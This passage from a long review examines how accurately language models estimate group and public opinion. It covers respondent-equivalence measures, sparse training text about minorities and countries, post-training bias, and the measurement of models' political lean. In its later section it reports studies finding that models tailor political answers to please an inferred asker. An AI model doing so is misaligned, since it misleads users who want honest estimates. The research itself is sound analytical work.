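Division greatly increases the model's squared error but barely changes the respondent's. On the policy, the model is still more accurate than a handful of people, since the average of five random answers is typically off by 22 points. But it is much less accurate than a poll of 1,000, which has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A pollster who knows the true sizes of the halves can reduce the error further by interviewing each half in proportion to its size. Only disagreement inside the halves then adds sampling error, and the model's estimate is less accurate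 than the average of four such respondents. Real polls also have other errors, such as those caused by people refusing to take part.

The main text of Amin and colleagues' paper treats V_hetero as the squared error of one respondent's answer, but by the appendix's definition V_hetero leaves out the variation inside subcommunities. For a yes/no question the full figure is

f*(1 − f*) = V_hetero + Σ w_c f_c(1 − f_c)

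For the comment, this sum is 0.0025 + 0.225, so one person's answer is typically off by 48 points, whereas V_hetero alone would give 5. The main text recommends a model over a single respondent when the model's squared error is below V_hetero. Under the appendix's definition of V_hetero, that rule would reject a model that is typically off by 10 points in favour of a respondent who is typically off by 48.

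The full formula also shows that the harm from misweighting is limited. V_hetero cannot exceed f*(1 − f*), so if misweighting is the only error, the estimate is worth at least 1/χ² respondents. When χ² is 0.16, that minimum is about six respondents, however much the halves disagree.

### Measuring a model's worth in respondents

Survey researchers already use this conversion for large but unrepresentative samples. *Missing data as data* defines the effective sample size of such a sample as the size of the simple random sample with the same mean squared error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of how many Indian adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose in mid-2021. The larger survey typically had 25,000 respondents and overestimated the share by 37 percentage points on average. A designed survey with about 2,700 respondents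 overestimated it by 14. On a yes/no question, a simple random sample of two people would typically come closer than 37 points.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, applied the idea to synthetic respondents. They picture a model as a call centre with a hidden pool of κ real people, one of whom answers each query. However many queries a researcher sends, the answers can reveal only what those κ people think. To estimate κ, they compute a confidence interval from a number of simulated answers and check whether it contains the human result. If the true share is 40% and the simulated one is 60%, a few simulated answers give a wide interval that probably includes 40%, but a hundred give a narrow one that excludes it. They look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human result for nearly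 all the test questions. Because they deliberately widen the intervals by a fixed factor, they then divide that number by the same factor.

On 385 questions from Pew surveys, OpenAI's GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models estimated how many pupils would answer correctly, all eight were worth about 20 or fewer. Huang and colleagues also use a chi-squared divergence, but theirs compares the model's answer shares with the human shares, rather than comparing the weights of subcommunities. In the 70/30 example, the reciprocal of their divergence is about 550 for the comment and 9 for the policy, close to the figures in the table.

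*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which sixteen models answered distribution questions. It measures how many respondents a model is worth by dividing the average squared error of one random respondent by that of the model. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth 6 to 23 respondents. Giving every answer an equal share was worth 4, and using another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10, more than any of the five open models.

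The models' training text may have included some of the older results. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a survey of 345 respondents on 21 questions from the widely cited General Social Survey, but no more accurate than a survey of 79 on any other survey programme. The researchers therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models were trained. On these, the models were as accurate as surveys of 7 to 49 respondents, probably because most of the polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better. On an evenly split question, a survey of 49 respondents has a typical error of 7 points, and a survey of 7 has a typical error of 19 points.

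*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) reports an "equivalent sample size" that measures how much data on a task a conventional machine-learning program needs to predict as well as the language model. It varied widely between economic variables and can't be compared with a number of poll respondents. The two polling measures also differ in scale. When Bang and colleagues applied a strict version of Huang and colleagues' formula to their own data, the typical result was about half what their own measure gave, though the models ranked in nearly the same order.

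Bang and colleagues' data also give a rough idea of how divided real groups are. If a researcher uses the overall poll result to estimate each party's opinion, the error is that party's distance from the group mean, so the average squared error roughly equals V_hetero with parties as the subcommunities. For Democrats, Republicans and independents, this estimate was as accurate as polling 11 respondents, so division between parties accounts for about 8% of the full variance of an answer. For men and women, in a related set of polls, it was as accurate as polling 179, so division accounts for less than 1%. In the policy example, division accounts for 64%.

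An average political question is therefore much less divided than the example. If a model misweighted the parties as badly as the two halves in the example, with χ² at 0.16, and made no other errors, it would be worth about 75 respondents on these polls. The measured values are all lower than that, so the models must also make other errors, such as mistakes about what each party thinks.

Accuracy also varies widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On the older surveys, half of Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were at least as accurate as a sample of 59 respondents would be expected to be, but the worst tenth of questions produced half of its total squared error. The bound suggests that highly divisive questions could be overrepresented in that tenth, but the published results are broken down by survey and country, not by how far subcommunities disagree.

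By this measure, models have been worth at least as much on political polls as on toxicity. In the toxicity experiment, one model estimate matched only three to five women's ratings, while even the weakest model in the new polls was worth about 7 respondents. Bang and colleagues also tested twelve models on predicting which of four chatbot replies people prefer, and the models were worth 5 to 14 annotators. The studies used different models and questions, so this is not evidence that politics is easier.

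As with toxicity, adding more models hardly helps. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were as accurate as 25 respondents, and the best one alone was as accurate as 23. When the best model missed a share by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) found that an error common to all models can cancel when a researcher compares two countries. If a model is 16 points too high in both, the difference between its estimates is still correct.

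A researcher can also use the number of respondents a model is worth to work out how much it would add to a survey. Bang and colleagues prove that if a model is worth r respondents, combining it with n random respondents and giving it the weight of r people is on average as accurate as interviewing n + r people. A model worth ten respondents would double the effective size of a sample of ten, but would increase that of a 1,000-person poll by only 1%.

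## Groups and opinions that are rare in the training data

A model's estimate of a group's opinion depends on text written by or about its members, and there is far more of this text for some groups than for others. Because of this imbalance, Amin and colleagues warn that long-tail data may amplify representation bias on politics and cultural values. Their data on chatbot conversations and recent work on international surveys allow a partial check of this warning.

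### How scarce text could distort an estimate

In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and each round of predictions slightly adjusts the model to make the right token more likely. A fact that appears in ten thousand documents leads to far more of these adjustments than a fact that appears in five. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about obscure subjects, recounts that Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that even large models have trouble memorizing facts that rarely appear in the training text. Later models have the same weakness. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote biographies for *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a smaller share of its claims were correct for obscure people than for well-known ones.

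According to the review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models often make fluent but false statements about rare topics instead of expressing uncertainty. *RPDR* adds that they tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. A model asked about a small group may therefore give a percentage that looks as definite as one for a large group but describes other people.

A model that has learned little about a group may answer with the wider population's opinion or with a stereotype of the group. Suppose 60% of a country and 40% of a small religious minority support a law. The model may give the national figure of 60% for the minority, which erases the difference. It could also follow a stereotype of the minority as firmly opposed and answer 15%, which more than doubles the difference. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* warns that simulated groups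 come out either flattened or as caricatures. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, found that 18 models relied heavily on party stereotypes and did worse on rarer kinds of Americans, such as Black Republicans.

Research on rare facts is only a rough guide to how well models estimate opinion. Somebody has usually written down where an obscure politician was born, but the share of a minority who support a particular law may not appear anywhere. The model then has to infer that share from what it has learned about the minority's religion, income or voting, which can work even if few documents mention the minority. A single widely reported poll can also supply the right number for people who have written almost nothing. The amount of text about a group therefore doesn't determine how accurate the estimate will be.

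### Small groups and loud groups

The size of the error also depends on which population the user asks about. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of a country, and a law has the support of 10% of the minority and 60% of everyone else. National support is 0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 10% = 59%. A model that ignores the minority estimates 60%, which is 1 point too high. Leaving out 2% of the people can shift the national figure by at most 2 points, even if the two groups disagree completely.

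If 10% of the minority hold an opinion and the model answers a question about them with the majority's 60%, the estimate is 50 points too high. Asking one randomly chosen member of the minority would give a better estimate, since a single yes or no is typically off by 30 points in this case.

A national estimate can still be far off if some people write much more than others. Suppose a tenth of the population writes half of all political text. In this tenth, 90% support the law, compared with 40% of everyone else. True support is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%. A model that weights opinions by how much text expresses them would estimate 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%.

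| Question about | Mistake | Truth | Estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole country | Ignores a 2% minority | 59% | 60% | 1 point |
| The 2% minority | Uses the majority's share | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| The whole country | Gives a vocal tenth half the weight | 45% | 65% | 20 points |

Groups that write a lot can therefore distort an estimate of national opinion on a contested law much more than small groups missing from the text. The error is smaller when the two sides' opinions are closer. If the vocal tenth and everyone else were only 10 points apart instead of 50, the same skewed text would produce an error of 4 points. This assumes that models weight people by how much they write, which is an empirical question.

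The vocal tenth is an invented example, but real training collections do lean left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the documents used for the main stage of training leaned left or right, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. In two collections used for post-training, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3 to 1. The imbalance may be even larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles when the researchers checked it against human labels of news stories. These figures count documents, not the number of people who wrote them.

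In Dolma 3, the largest of the collections, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1, so they make up 64% of the documents that take a side. If a country had equal numbers on the left and right, and 90% of the left and 10% of the right supported a law, overall support would be 50%. A model that weighted the two sides by their share of these documents would estimate 61%. An error of 11 points is large for a poll, but a model could avoid it if it has learned from election results that the two sides are about equal in size.

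### Narrower groups in the conversation data

Amin and colleagues tested how a group's rarity affects models' error with DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. More than 100 people judged whether the chatbot's last reply in each conversation was safe. The researchers asked 16 models what percentage of a given group would call the reply unsafe, then narrowed the group step by step. They expected error to increase because less text describes a narrower group.

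Error increased in all 16 models as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But error fell in eight of the models as the group narrowed from Generation Z (people born from about 1997 on) to Gen Z men and then to Gen Z men with no more than a high-school education. In GPT-5.1, growing bias accounted for the rise in error among the college-educated groups, while both bias and variance fell as the Gen Z group narrowed.

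Amin and colleagues suggest that less-educated young men may be well represented in training text even though they are a narrow group. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not count how much text represents the group. Without such a count, the long-tail explanation fits both high and low errors, because one can always claim that a group with a low error was well represented.

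Some of the increase among college-educated women may also come from sampling error in the "true" shares, since a narrower group has fewer raters. If 30% of a group would call a reply unsafe, sampling error adds about 0.004 to the measured squared error with 50 raters and 0.021 with ten. Measured error would then rise as the group narrows even if the model's estimates stayed equally good. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that sampling error explains only part of the increase, because random errors in the true shares should mostly cancel when bias is averaged over 350 conversations. They cancel less well if the same few women rated many of the conversations. Measured error fell for the narrowest Gen Z group even though sampling error should have raised it there too.

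A model that ignores the group altogether could produce both patterns. As an invented example, suppose a model predicts that 30% of any group would call a reply unsafe. If the true shares are 28% for college graduates and 45% for college-educated Black or Latino women, its error grows from 2 points for the broader group to 15 for the narrower one. If the true shares are 40% for Gen Z and 32% for less-educated Gen Z men, its error shrinks from 10 points to 2. Error measured one group at a time therefore isn't enough to tell how much a model has learned about the group.

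### Telling two groups apart

Amin and colleagues avoided this problem in the toxicity experiment by testing whether estimates capture the difference between two groups. The best models did about as well as people at estimating the difference between women and men, but people did better on the difference between men and non-binary people. When men estimated men's judgments and non-binary people estimated non-binary people's, the estimated differences had a correlation of 0.31 with the true differences and correctly showed which group would object more for 68% of the comments. Among the 19 models, DeepSeek-R1 32B reached a correlation of only 0.05, Qwen3 32B with reasoning 0.07, and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort just under 0.08. Only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning effort came close to the human result.

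Amin and colleagues attribute the gap to the scarcity of non-binary perspectives in training data. GPT-5.1's success at lower reasoning effort complicates this explanation. The model had the same training text at every setting, so it must have learned something about the difference, and longer reasoning seems to have kept it from using that knowledge. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters could not tell groups apart at all, but larger models were not always better. Averaged over the comparisons of men with women and with non-binary people, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31 at 14 billion parameters and 0.17 at 32 billion.

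The human lead is also less certain than it looks. The p-values for the three weak models lie between 0.02 and 0.03, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if people and the model were equally good. These values match a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in favour of humans. In a two-sided test on 120 comments, only the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 would stay below the usual 0.05 threshold, and with 19 models, some low p-values would occur by chance. Noise in the ratings does not explain the lead, since it lowers the correlations of people and models alike. A real human advantage is likely because nearly all the models fell short, but the experiment does not establish its size.

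Neither humans nor models predicted the differences between women and non-binary people. Amin and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely agree, because the measured differences have a standard deviation of only 0.032, or about 3 points. That figure looks too small for the number of raters. With about 15 non-binary raters and 55 women per comment, sampling noise alone would produce differences of around 14 points for a comment that 63% of each group call toxic. If 0.032 is a variance, the standard deviation is 18 points and much of it is noise, so the data would not show whether the groups agree.

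### Accuracy across 59 countries

Countries offer a broader test because they contribute very different amounts of text to the web. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of nine open models from 2023 and 2024 with human answers to 160 World Values Survey questions in 59 countries. They formed 2,420 groups by combining a country with two of four traits (gender, age, education and income), told each model to answer as a member of each group, and recorded the probability it gave each answer option. Their accuracy score is 1 when the model's probabilities exactly match the shares of people who chose each answer, and falls as the difference grows.

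The models were more accurate for North America, Europe and Australia than for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income per person, internet use and quality of government. It was also higher in countries with more individualistic cultures. Jian and colleagues consider scarce training data a likely cause, but they did not measure it. Since rich countries tend to have all of these features, the correlations can't show whether the amount of training text or something else explains the differences in accuracy. For instance, the models may give Western answers by default, which would be more accurate for countries with similar values.

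Accuracy differed moderately between countries, with a standard deviation of 3% to 5% of a model's average accuracy. For GLM-4-9B, the most accurate model, the standard deviation was less than 0.04 and the average was 0.74. The averages of the nine models ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, so the choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of country. The most accurate models were not the most consistent across countries, and GLM-4-9B was among the less consistent ones.

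Jian and colleagues looked more closely at Iraq, comparing GLM-4-9B's estimates with real Iraqi and American answers. On more than half of all questions, the model's estimate for Iraq was closer to the American answers than to the Iraqi ones. This fits the idea that models substitute the opinions of a well-documented public for those of a poorly documented one. On one question, more than 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans said they trust their family "completely", while the model estimated around 40% for both. This is an imperfect example of substitution because 40% is far too low for Americans as well.

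A model can also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. When forced to choose between freedom and security, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. Prompted in English, Qwen2.5-72B estimated that 100% of Jordanians would choose freedom. Prompted in Arabic, it estimated that 79% would choose security. The model's training text was the same in both cases, so a lack of text about Jordan cannot fully explain the first answer. Prompts in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish usually improved accuracy for countries that speak the language, but they reduced it for some models.

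Jian and colleagues also ran something close to an experiment on the amount of training text, comparing Llama 2 7B with versions trained further on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish text. Average accuracy improved slightly for all six language groups. Arabic-speaking countries gained about 1.6% on average, ranging from a loss of 1.2% in Jordan to a gain of 3.4% in Morocco. Adding more text in a language is a crude remedy because most of it has nothing to do with what people in a particular country value. Showing the model how the same group had answered three related questions worked better. For GLM-4-9B, it cut the relative spread between countries almost in half.

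These results come from fairly old and mostly small models, and they rely on option probabilities, which earlier comparisons found to be a poor way to elicit opinion shares. However, Jian and colleagues report that written answers gave similar results in their setting. Bang and colleagues also found the advantage of Western countries in all sixteen newer models that they asked for percentages.

### Ethnic and religious groups in Singapore

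Singapore has a Chinese majority, large Malay and Indian minorities, and several sizeable religions, so researchers can compare communities within one country. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 World Values Survey questions. They defined 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity, religion or a combination of two of these, and asked models for each group's most common answer. GPT-4.1 got 57.4% of the answers right on the combinations they set aside for testing. Models did better when told to answer as young, male, Chinese or Christian Singaporeans. Lam and colleagues, summarizing this work, report that accuracy was much lower for Malays aged 35 to 44.

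Christians are a minority in Singapore but a very common subject of English-language text, so the models' greater accuracy for them suggests that presence in the training text matters more than presence in the population. If accuracy depended on a community's size within the country, the models should have been more accurate for Buddhists than for Christians. However, Tan and colleagues did not measure the training text, and Christian Singaporeans may simply give answers closer to the models' defaults.

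Opinion in small groups is also harder to measure. Tan and colleagues required at least 30 respondents per group and question, but with so few people, which of ten answers is most common can easily be a matter of chance. They point out that the most common answer's lead over the runner-up was no smaller in small groups, but the same lead is less reliable with 30 respondents than with 1,000. Even a perfect estimator would therefore be marked wrong more often for small groups.

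Training smaller models on the survey answers raised accuracy by an average of 17.4% on combinations of traits missing from the training data. But it widened the differences between groups on measures that count how far off an answer is. More data about a country can therefore help its best-covered communities most.

Lam and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.4 on the same survey by simulating each of the 2,012 respondents thirty times. Across 27 questions, the simulated average differed from the real one by about 0.4 standard deviations, which makes it no more accurate than the average of about seven random respondents. The errors were larger on immigration (0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations) than on moral questions (about 0.3). When asked whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees, Singaporeans averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). The simulated average was 1.76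 when the model answered the questionnaire in parts and 1.30 when it answered everything at once.

Some of these errors look as if the simulated respondents came from a more liberal public than Singapore's. On a ten-point scale of how justifiable divorce is, the real average was 4.1 and the simulated averages were above 6. Others don't fit this explanation. The real average for wrongly claiming government benefits was 2.5, but practically every simulated respondent answered 1, "never justifiable". This looks more like synthetic respondents' tendency to repeat the most typical answer, which would also affect a well-documented country. Since Lam and colleagues tested only Singapore, their results do not show whether limited coverage of the country in the training text made the estimates worse.

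### Counting the training text

Almost all of this work uses a group's size, wealth or language to infer how often it appears in the training text. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. For each of 17 countries and territories from the World Values Survey, it counts how often the names of the ten largest metropolitan areas appear in a billion tokens of web text.

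For each place, they measured how well the general ability of 35 open models, as judged by standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, predicted their error in estimating its survey answers. General ability explained 60% of the variation in error for Canada but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. This percentage tended to be higher for places whose cities appeared more often in the text, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Someone choosing a model can therefore rely more on general test scores for Canada than for Pakistan. But the researchers did not compare the city counts with the size of the models' errors, so the result does not show that estimates are less accurate for places mentioned less often.

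The count is also an indirect measure of how much the models could learn about a country's opinions. A news report about a flood in Karachi adds to Pakistan's total but gives no information about Pakistani opinion, and the 35 models learned mostly from collections other than the one Ziems and colleagues sampled.

In a separate experiment, Ziems and colleagues tested 85 small models trained on the same web text with different amounts of computing power. Error fell steadily as computing power increased, even for Myanmar, so scarce text did not prevent the models from improving. The researchers estimate that about 83 times more computing power could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it extends a straight line that would soon predict errors below zero.

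Ceron and colleagues measured the content of training text more directly. Across eight policy issues, the balance of documents for and against a policy correlated at 0.88 with the position models took when asked whether they agreed with political statements. This is strong evidence that a model's own leanings resemble those of its training text, though it rests on only eight issues. The researchers did not ask the models to estimate any group's opinion.

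Bias can also come from post-training, not only from skewed text. Amin and colleagues compared models' estimates of women's toxicity judgments before and after post-training. The average bias rose from about 1 point to 10 for Google's Gemma 3 12B, and from about 2 points to 9 for Ministral 3 14B, from the French company Mistral. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, and women are a well-documented group, so rarer groups could show a different pattern.

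The claim that long-tail data amplify bias in contested domains therefore remains a conjecture. None of these studies did everything needed to test it. Researchers would need to count the text about many groups, ask a model to estimate those groups' opinions on both divisive and uncontroversial questions, and check whether having little text about a group worsens the estimates more on the divisive questions.

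## Moral and policy questions, where a model may answer by its own standard

A model could have learned exactly what a group thinks and still report the wrong percentage. This would be processing bias, and post-training is a likely source. A base model has only learned to predict text. In post-training, its developer trains it on examples of good answers and rewards the replies that human raters or other models prefer. The model learns to follow instructions and avoid offensive replies, but it may also acquire a fairly firm standard for what is toxic, fair or morally acceptable. That standard could affect its answer when someone asks how other people judge these things.

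### What post-training changes

In their comparison of models before and after post-training, Amin and colleagues also measured how much the estimates of women's toxicity judgments varied.

| Model | Version | Absolute bias | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Post-trained | 0.098 | 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Base | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Post-trained | 0.092 | 0.0005 |

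Post-training made Gemma's answers much more consistent but moved their average further from the truth. For a single answer, the post-trained version was still better. If Gemma's bias were the same on every comment, one answer would typically be off by 18 points from the base version and by 10 from the post-trained version. The base version would be more accurate only for a user who averaged four or more answers.

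The same calculation for Ministral gives the base version a slightly lower mean squared error even on a single answer (0.0083 against 0.0090). But Amin and colleagues report that post-trained models had the lower error on single answers. If that includes Ministral 14B, the base version's estimates must have been too high on some comments and too low on others, and these errors cancelled in its average bias. Its small bias is therefore weak evidence that it represented women's opinions more accurately. Amin and colleagues call the comparison soft evidence because it can't separate processing bias from representation bias.

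Other experiments show that post-training makes answers more consistent. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B each answered 200 questions ten times. The base version's ten answers to a question fell into 9.3 clusters on average, compared with 3.6 for the post-trained version.

Post-training changes more than the steadiness of a model's answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict individual people's responses in hundreds of psychology experiments, using about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants. Base models predicted better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap was small but grew across generations of the Qwen family, from an effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The post-trained models also picked the most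 common human response less often, which would not happen if they had only become more decisive. However, the paper tested predictions of individual choices, not group percentages.

Post-training can also help. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) follows one small open model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training stages. Post-training moved its answers closer to those in the World Values Survey but further from those in two other survey collections. The effect seems to depend on whether the surveyed population resembles the one whose preferences shaped the training.

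### Criterion drift

Amin and colleagues read some of the chains of reasoning that models wrote before answering, to find out why reasoning often made toxicity estimates worse. In one case, Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. Its reasoning was that the comment attacks men, and non-binary people are not men, so they are not its target. But 89% of the non-binary raters had called the comment toxic. With about 15 raters per comment, the standard error of that figure is around 8 points, far too small to explain the 47-point gap.

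Amin and colleagues call the general pattern criterion drift. The model is asked what share of a group would call a comment toxic, but while reasoning it starts to judge whether the comment *is* toxic under some rule. They report this pattern across all the reasoning chains they inspected.

"MEN ARE TRASH" is an imperfect example of criterion drift. The definitions in the standard prompt counted hateful language about people's gender as toxic, so a model that applied them should have given a high figure. Qwen3 32B's answer seems instead to rest on an invented rule about who is entitled to take offence, and on the assumption that non-binary people follow it. This is at least partly a mistake about the group. Amin and colleagues say that reasoning about the group's identity can lead to criterion drift, though it isn't the main route. They describe the analysis as preliminary, and a model's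 written reasoning doesn't always show what produced its answer.

Reasoning tended to lower the estimates, which could help or hurt. Let b be the model's bias without reasoning and d the shift that reasoning adds. The squared bias goes from b² to (b + d)², a change of

d(2b + d)

A downward shift (negative d) reduces the error only if the original estimate was too high (positive b) by more than half the size of the shift. On average, 63% of non-binary raters called a comment toxic. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B estimated 79%, which is 16 points too high, so a downward shift of 10 points would leave it only 6 points too high. Qwen3 32B started at 61%, 2 points too low, and the same shift would make it 12 points too low. In the actual results, error fell for Qwen3 8B and rose for Qwen3 32B and for GPT-5.4 nano, which had started at 59%.

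An improvement after reasoning may therefore come from one error offsetting another, so it doesn't prove that the model thought more carefully about the group. Amin and colleagues observed all this when studying toxicity, but reasoning may affect estimates of poll results differently.

### Why the risk may be greater on normative questions

Criterion drift could do more damage on moral and policy questions. This is an inference, not a finding. Suppose a model's estimate is a mixture of the true group mean f* and the answer s that the model itself would give:

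f̂ = (1 − λ)f* + λs

The error is then λ(s − f*). Suppose the model favours a policy, so s = 1, and its own view has weight λ = 0.2. Suppose also that a country is half liberal and half conservative.

| Group | True support | Estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Conservatives | 20% | 36% | 16 points |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

When a model answers by its own standard, the error is largest for the people who disagree with it most. If the model takes the liberal side on most issues, its estimates will err in that direction on most questions, and averaging twenty questions into an index of public opinion will not remove the error. More of the error would cancel in toxicity ratings, where the model's standard could be too strict for one comment and too lenient for another.

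There are reasons to doubt this picture. Pollsters have asked about many policies for decades, and a model that has learned the published figures can rely less on its own view. The mixture implies that a model will make liberals and conservatives look too similar, but Bang and colleagues found simulated Democrats and Republicans too far apart, at least when models played individual people. And in the toxicity experiment, post-training seems to have raised some estimates while reasoning lowered them, so it isn't obvious whether a trained standard will raise or lower a model's estimates.

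The argument holds only if models lean in a consistent direction on such questions and this lean affects their estimates of other people's opinions. There is much more evidence on the first condition than on the second.

### How far models lean, and the dispute over measuring it

Most measurements put chat models left of centre by American standards. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2025) used four methods. He compared models' wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, measured how warmly they wrote about public figures, and gave them political orientation tests. Chat models were left of centre by all four methods, while base models leaned left much less or not at all.

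Newer models give similar results, though Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, is a partial exception. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn political scenarios. On a scale from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok scored about −8, which did not differ significantly from zero. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examines which arguments eight models choose and emphasize when they discuss an issue. All eight, including Grok 4, leaned left on economic questions and libertarian on social ones by each of three measures. The size of the lean depended on the measure, and the ranking of the models also changed somewhat between measures.

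The dispute is about what such scores mean, and one criticism is that they depend on the test's design. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements, to eight models in 14 languages, and varied the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions moved considerably with these details. In this design, a model that answers at random scores at the exact centre. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model is moderate or that it is answering largely at random, which may be why base models look centrist on such tests.

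Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They asked six models the 500 Pew survey questions on which the parties differ most. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. This share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began by saying that the asker was a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat. In a smaller test, the models had to pick the answer that the asker wanted to hear. When the asker was unidentified, they picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

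Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a model's measured lean comes partly from answers tailored to please a presumed left-leaning researcher. They note that the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right when answering a conservative. This is limited evidence, because they compared only six models and a model that starts further left has further to move. Still, their main result is hard to reconcile with a fixed ideology. If s in the formula above depends on who is asking, two users who request the same estimate could get different percentages. This is a guess, since Törnberg and Schimmel did not ask for estimates of public opinion.

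A model's apparent opinion can also depend on whether the user asks for it directly or argues with the model. According to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a model that declines to give an opinion on abortion when asked directly may still concede point after point to a user who argues for one side. A questionnaire, which only asks directly, would record this model as neutral.

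There is also no agreed neutral point from which to measure a model's lean. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that neither the midpoint of a test nor the average opinion of the public counts as neutral. They define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides of an issue approve of equally and as much as possible. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues. On average, the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick got more approval from the liberal side, but those of Grok 4.1 did not. On a few issues, most models' answers got more approval from conservatives.

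Post-training probably accounts for some of the lean, but how much is uncertain. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve ideology scales to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found the post-trained version 11% more liberal on average. Most of this difference comes from a sexism scale, on which the two versions differed by 95% of the range. Without that scale, the average difference is about 3%. The base version strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale, which may reflect a tendency to agree with whatever it reads rather than a view about sexism.

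Most chat models therefore seem to lean consistently to the left of the American public under ordinary questioning. The size of this lean isn't fixed for a given model, and a single questionnaire score is a poor guide to how far the model's view might shift an estimate of group opinion.

### Whether the lean affects estimates of the public

Neuman and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether models' own views affect their estimates of public opinion. They had seven models fill in the ideology scales twice, once with their own answers and once with those they expected from a typical politically active American. ChatGPT and Perplexity, the two most liberal models, also estimated a more liberal public than the others did, as such an effect would predict.

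The results on one scale don't fit this pattern. On a ten-question Pew index that runs from −10 (liberal) to +10 (conservative), the American average has long been about zero. All seven models estimated it at between 0 and 1, even though ChatGPT, answering for itself, had picked the liberal answer to every question. Pew has used this index since 1994, so the models may have learned its results. A model's own view may affect its estimates mainly when it has no published figure to use, but seven models are too few to establish that.

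*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes a similar comparison on everyday statements, in which models answered whether they agreed with each one and whether most people would. The two answers matched about 90% of the time. The models may have used their own view as their estimate of everyone else's. But most people do agree with most commonsense statements, so a model that holds ordinary views and estimates public opinion accurately would also give matching answers.

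*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that models overestimated how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris during the 2024 presidential campaign. This error is consistent with a leftward lean in the models, but the researchers caution that they measured the models' estimates of public opinion, not the models' own preferences. Left-leaning or outdated training text could produce the same error.

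The standard a model learns in training may also favour caution instead of one side. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three small models labelled tweets about abortion as "for", "against" or "no side". Human annotators labelled 67.5% of the tweets "against", while two of the models labelled 43.9% that way and the third 27.9%. All three labelled many of the opposing tweets "no side". If models did the same when estimating a population's opinions, they would overstate the share of people who take no side.

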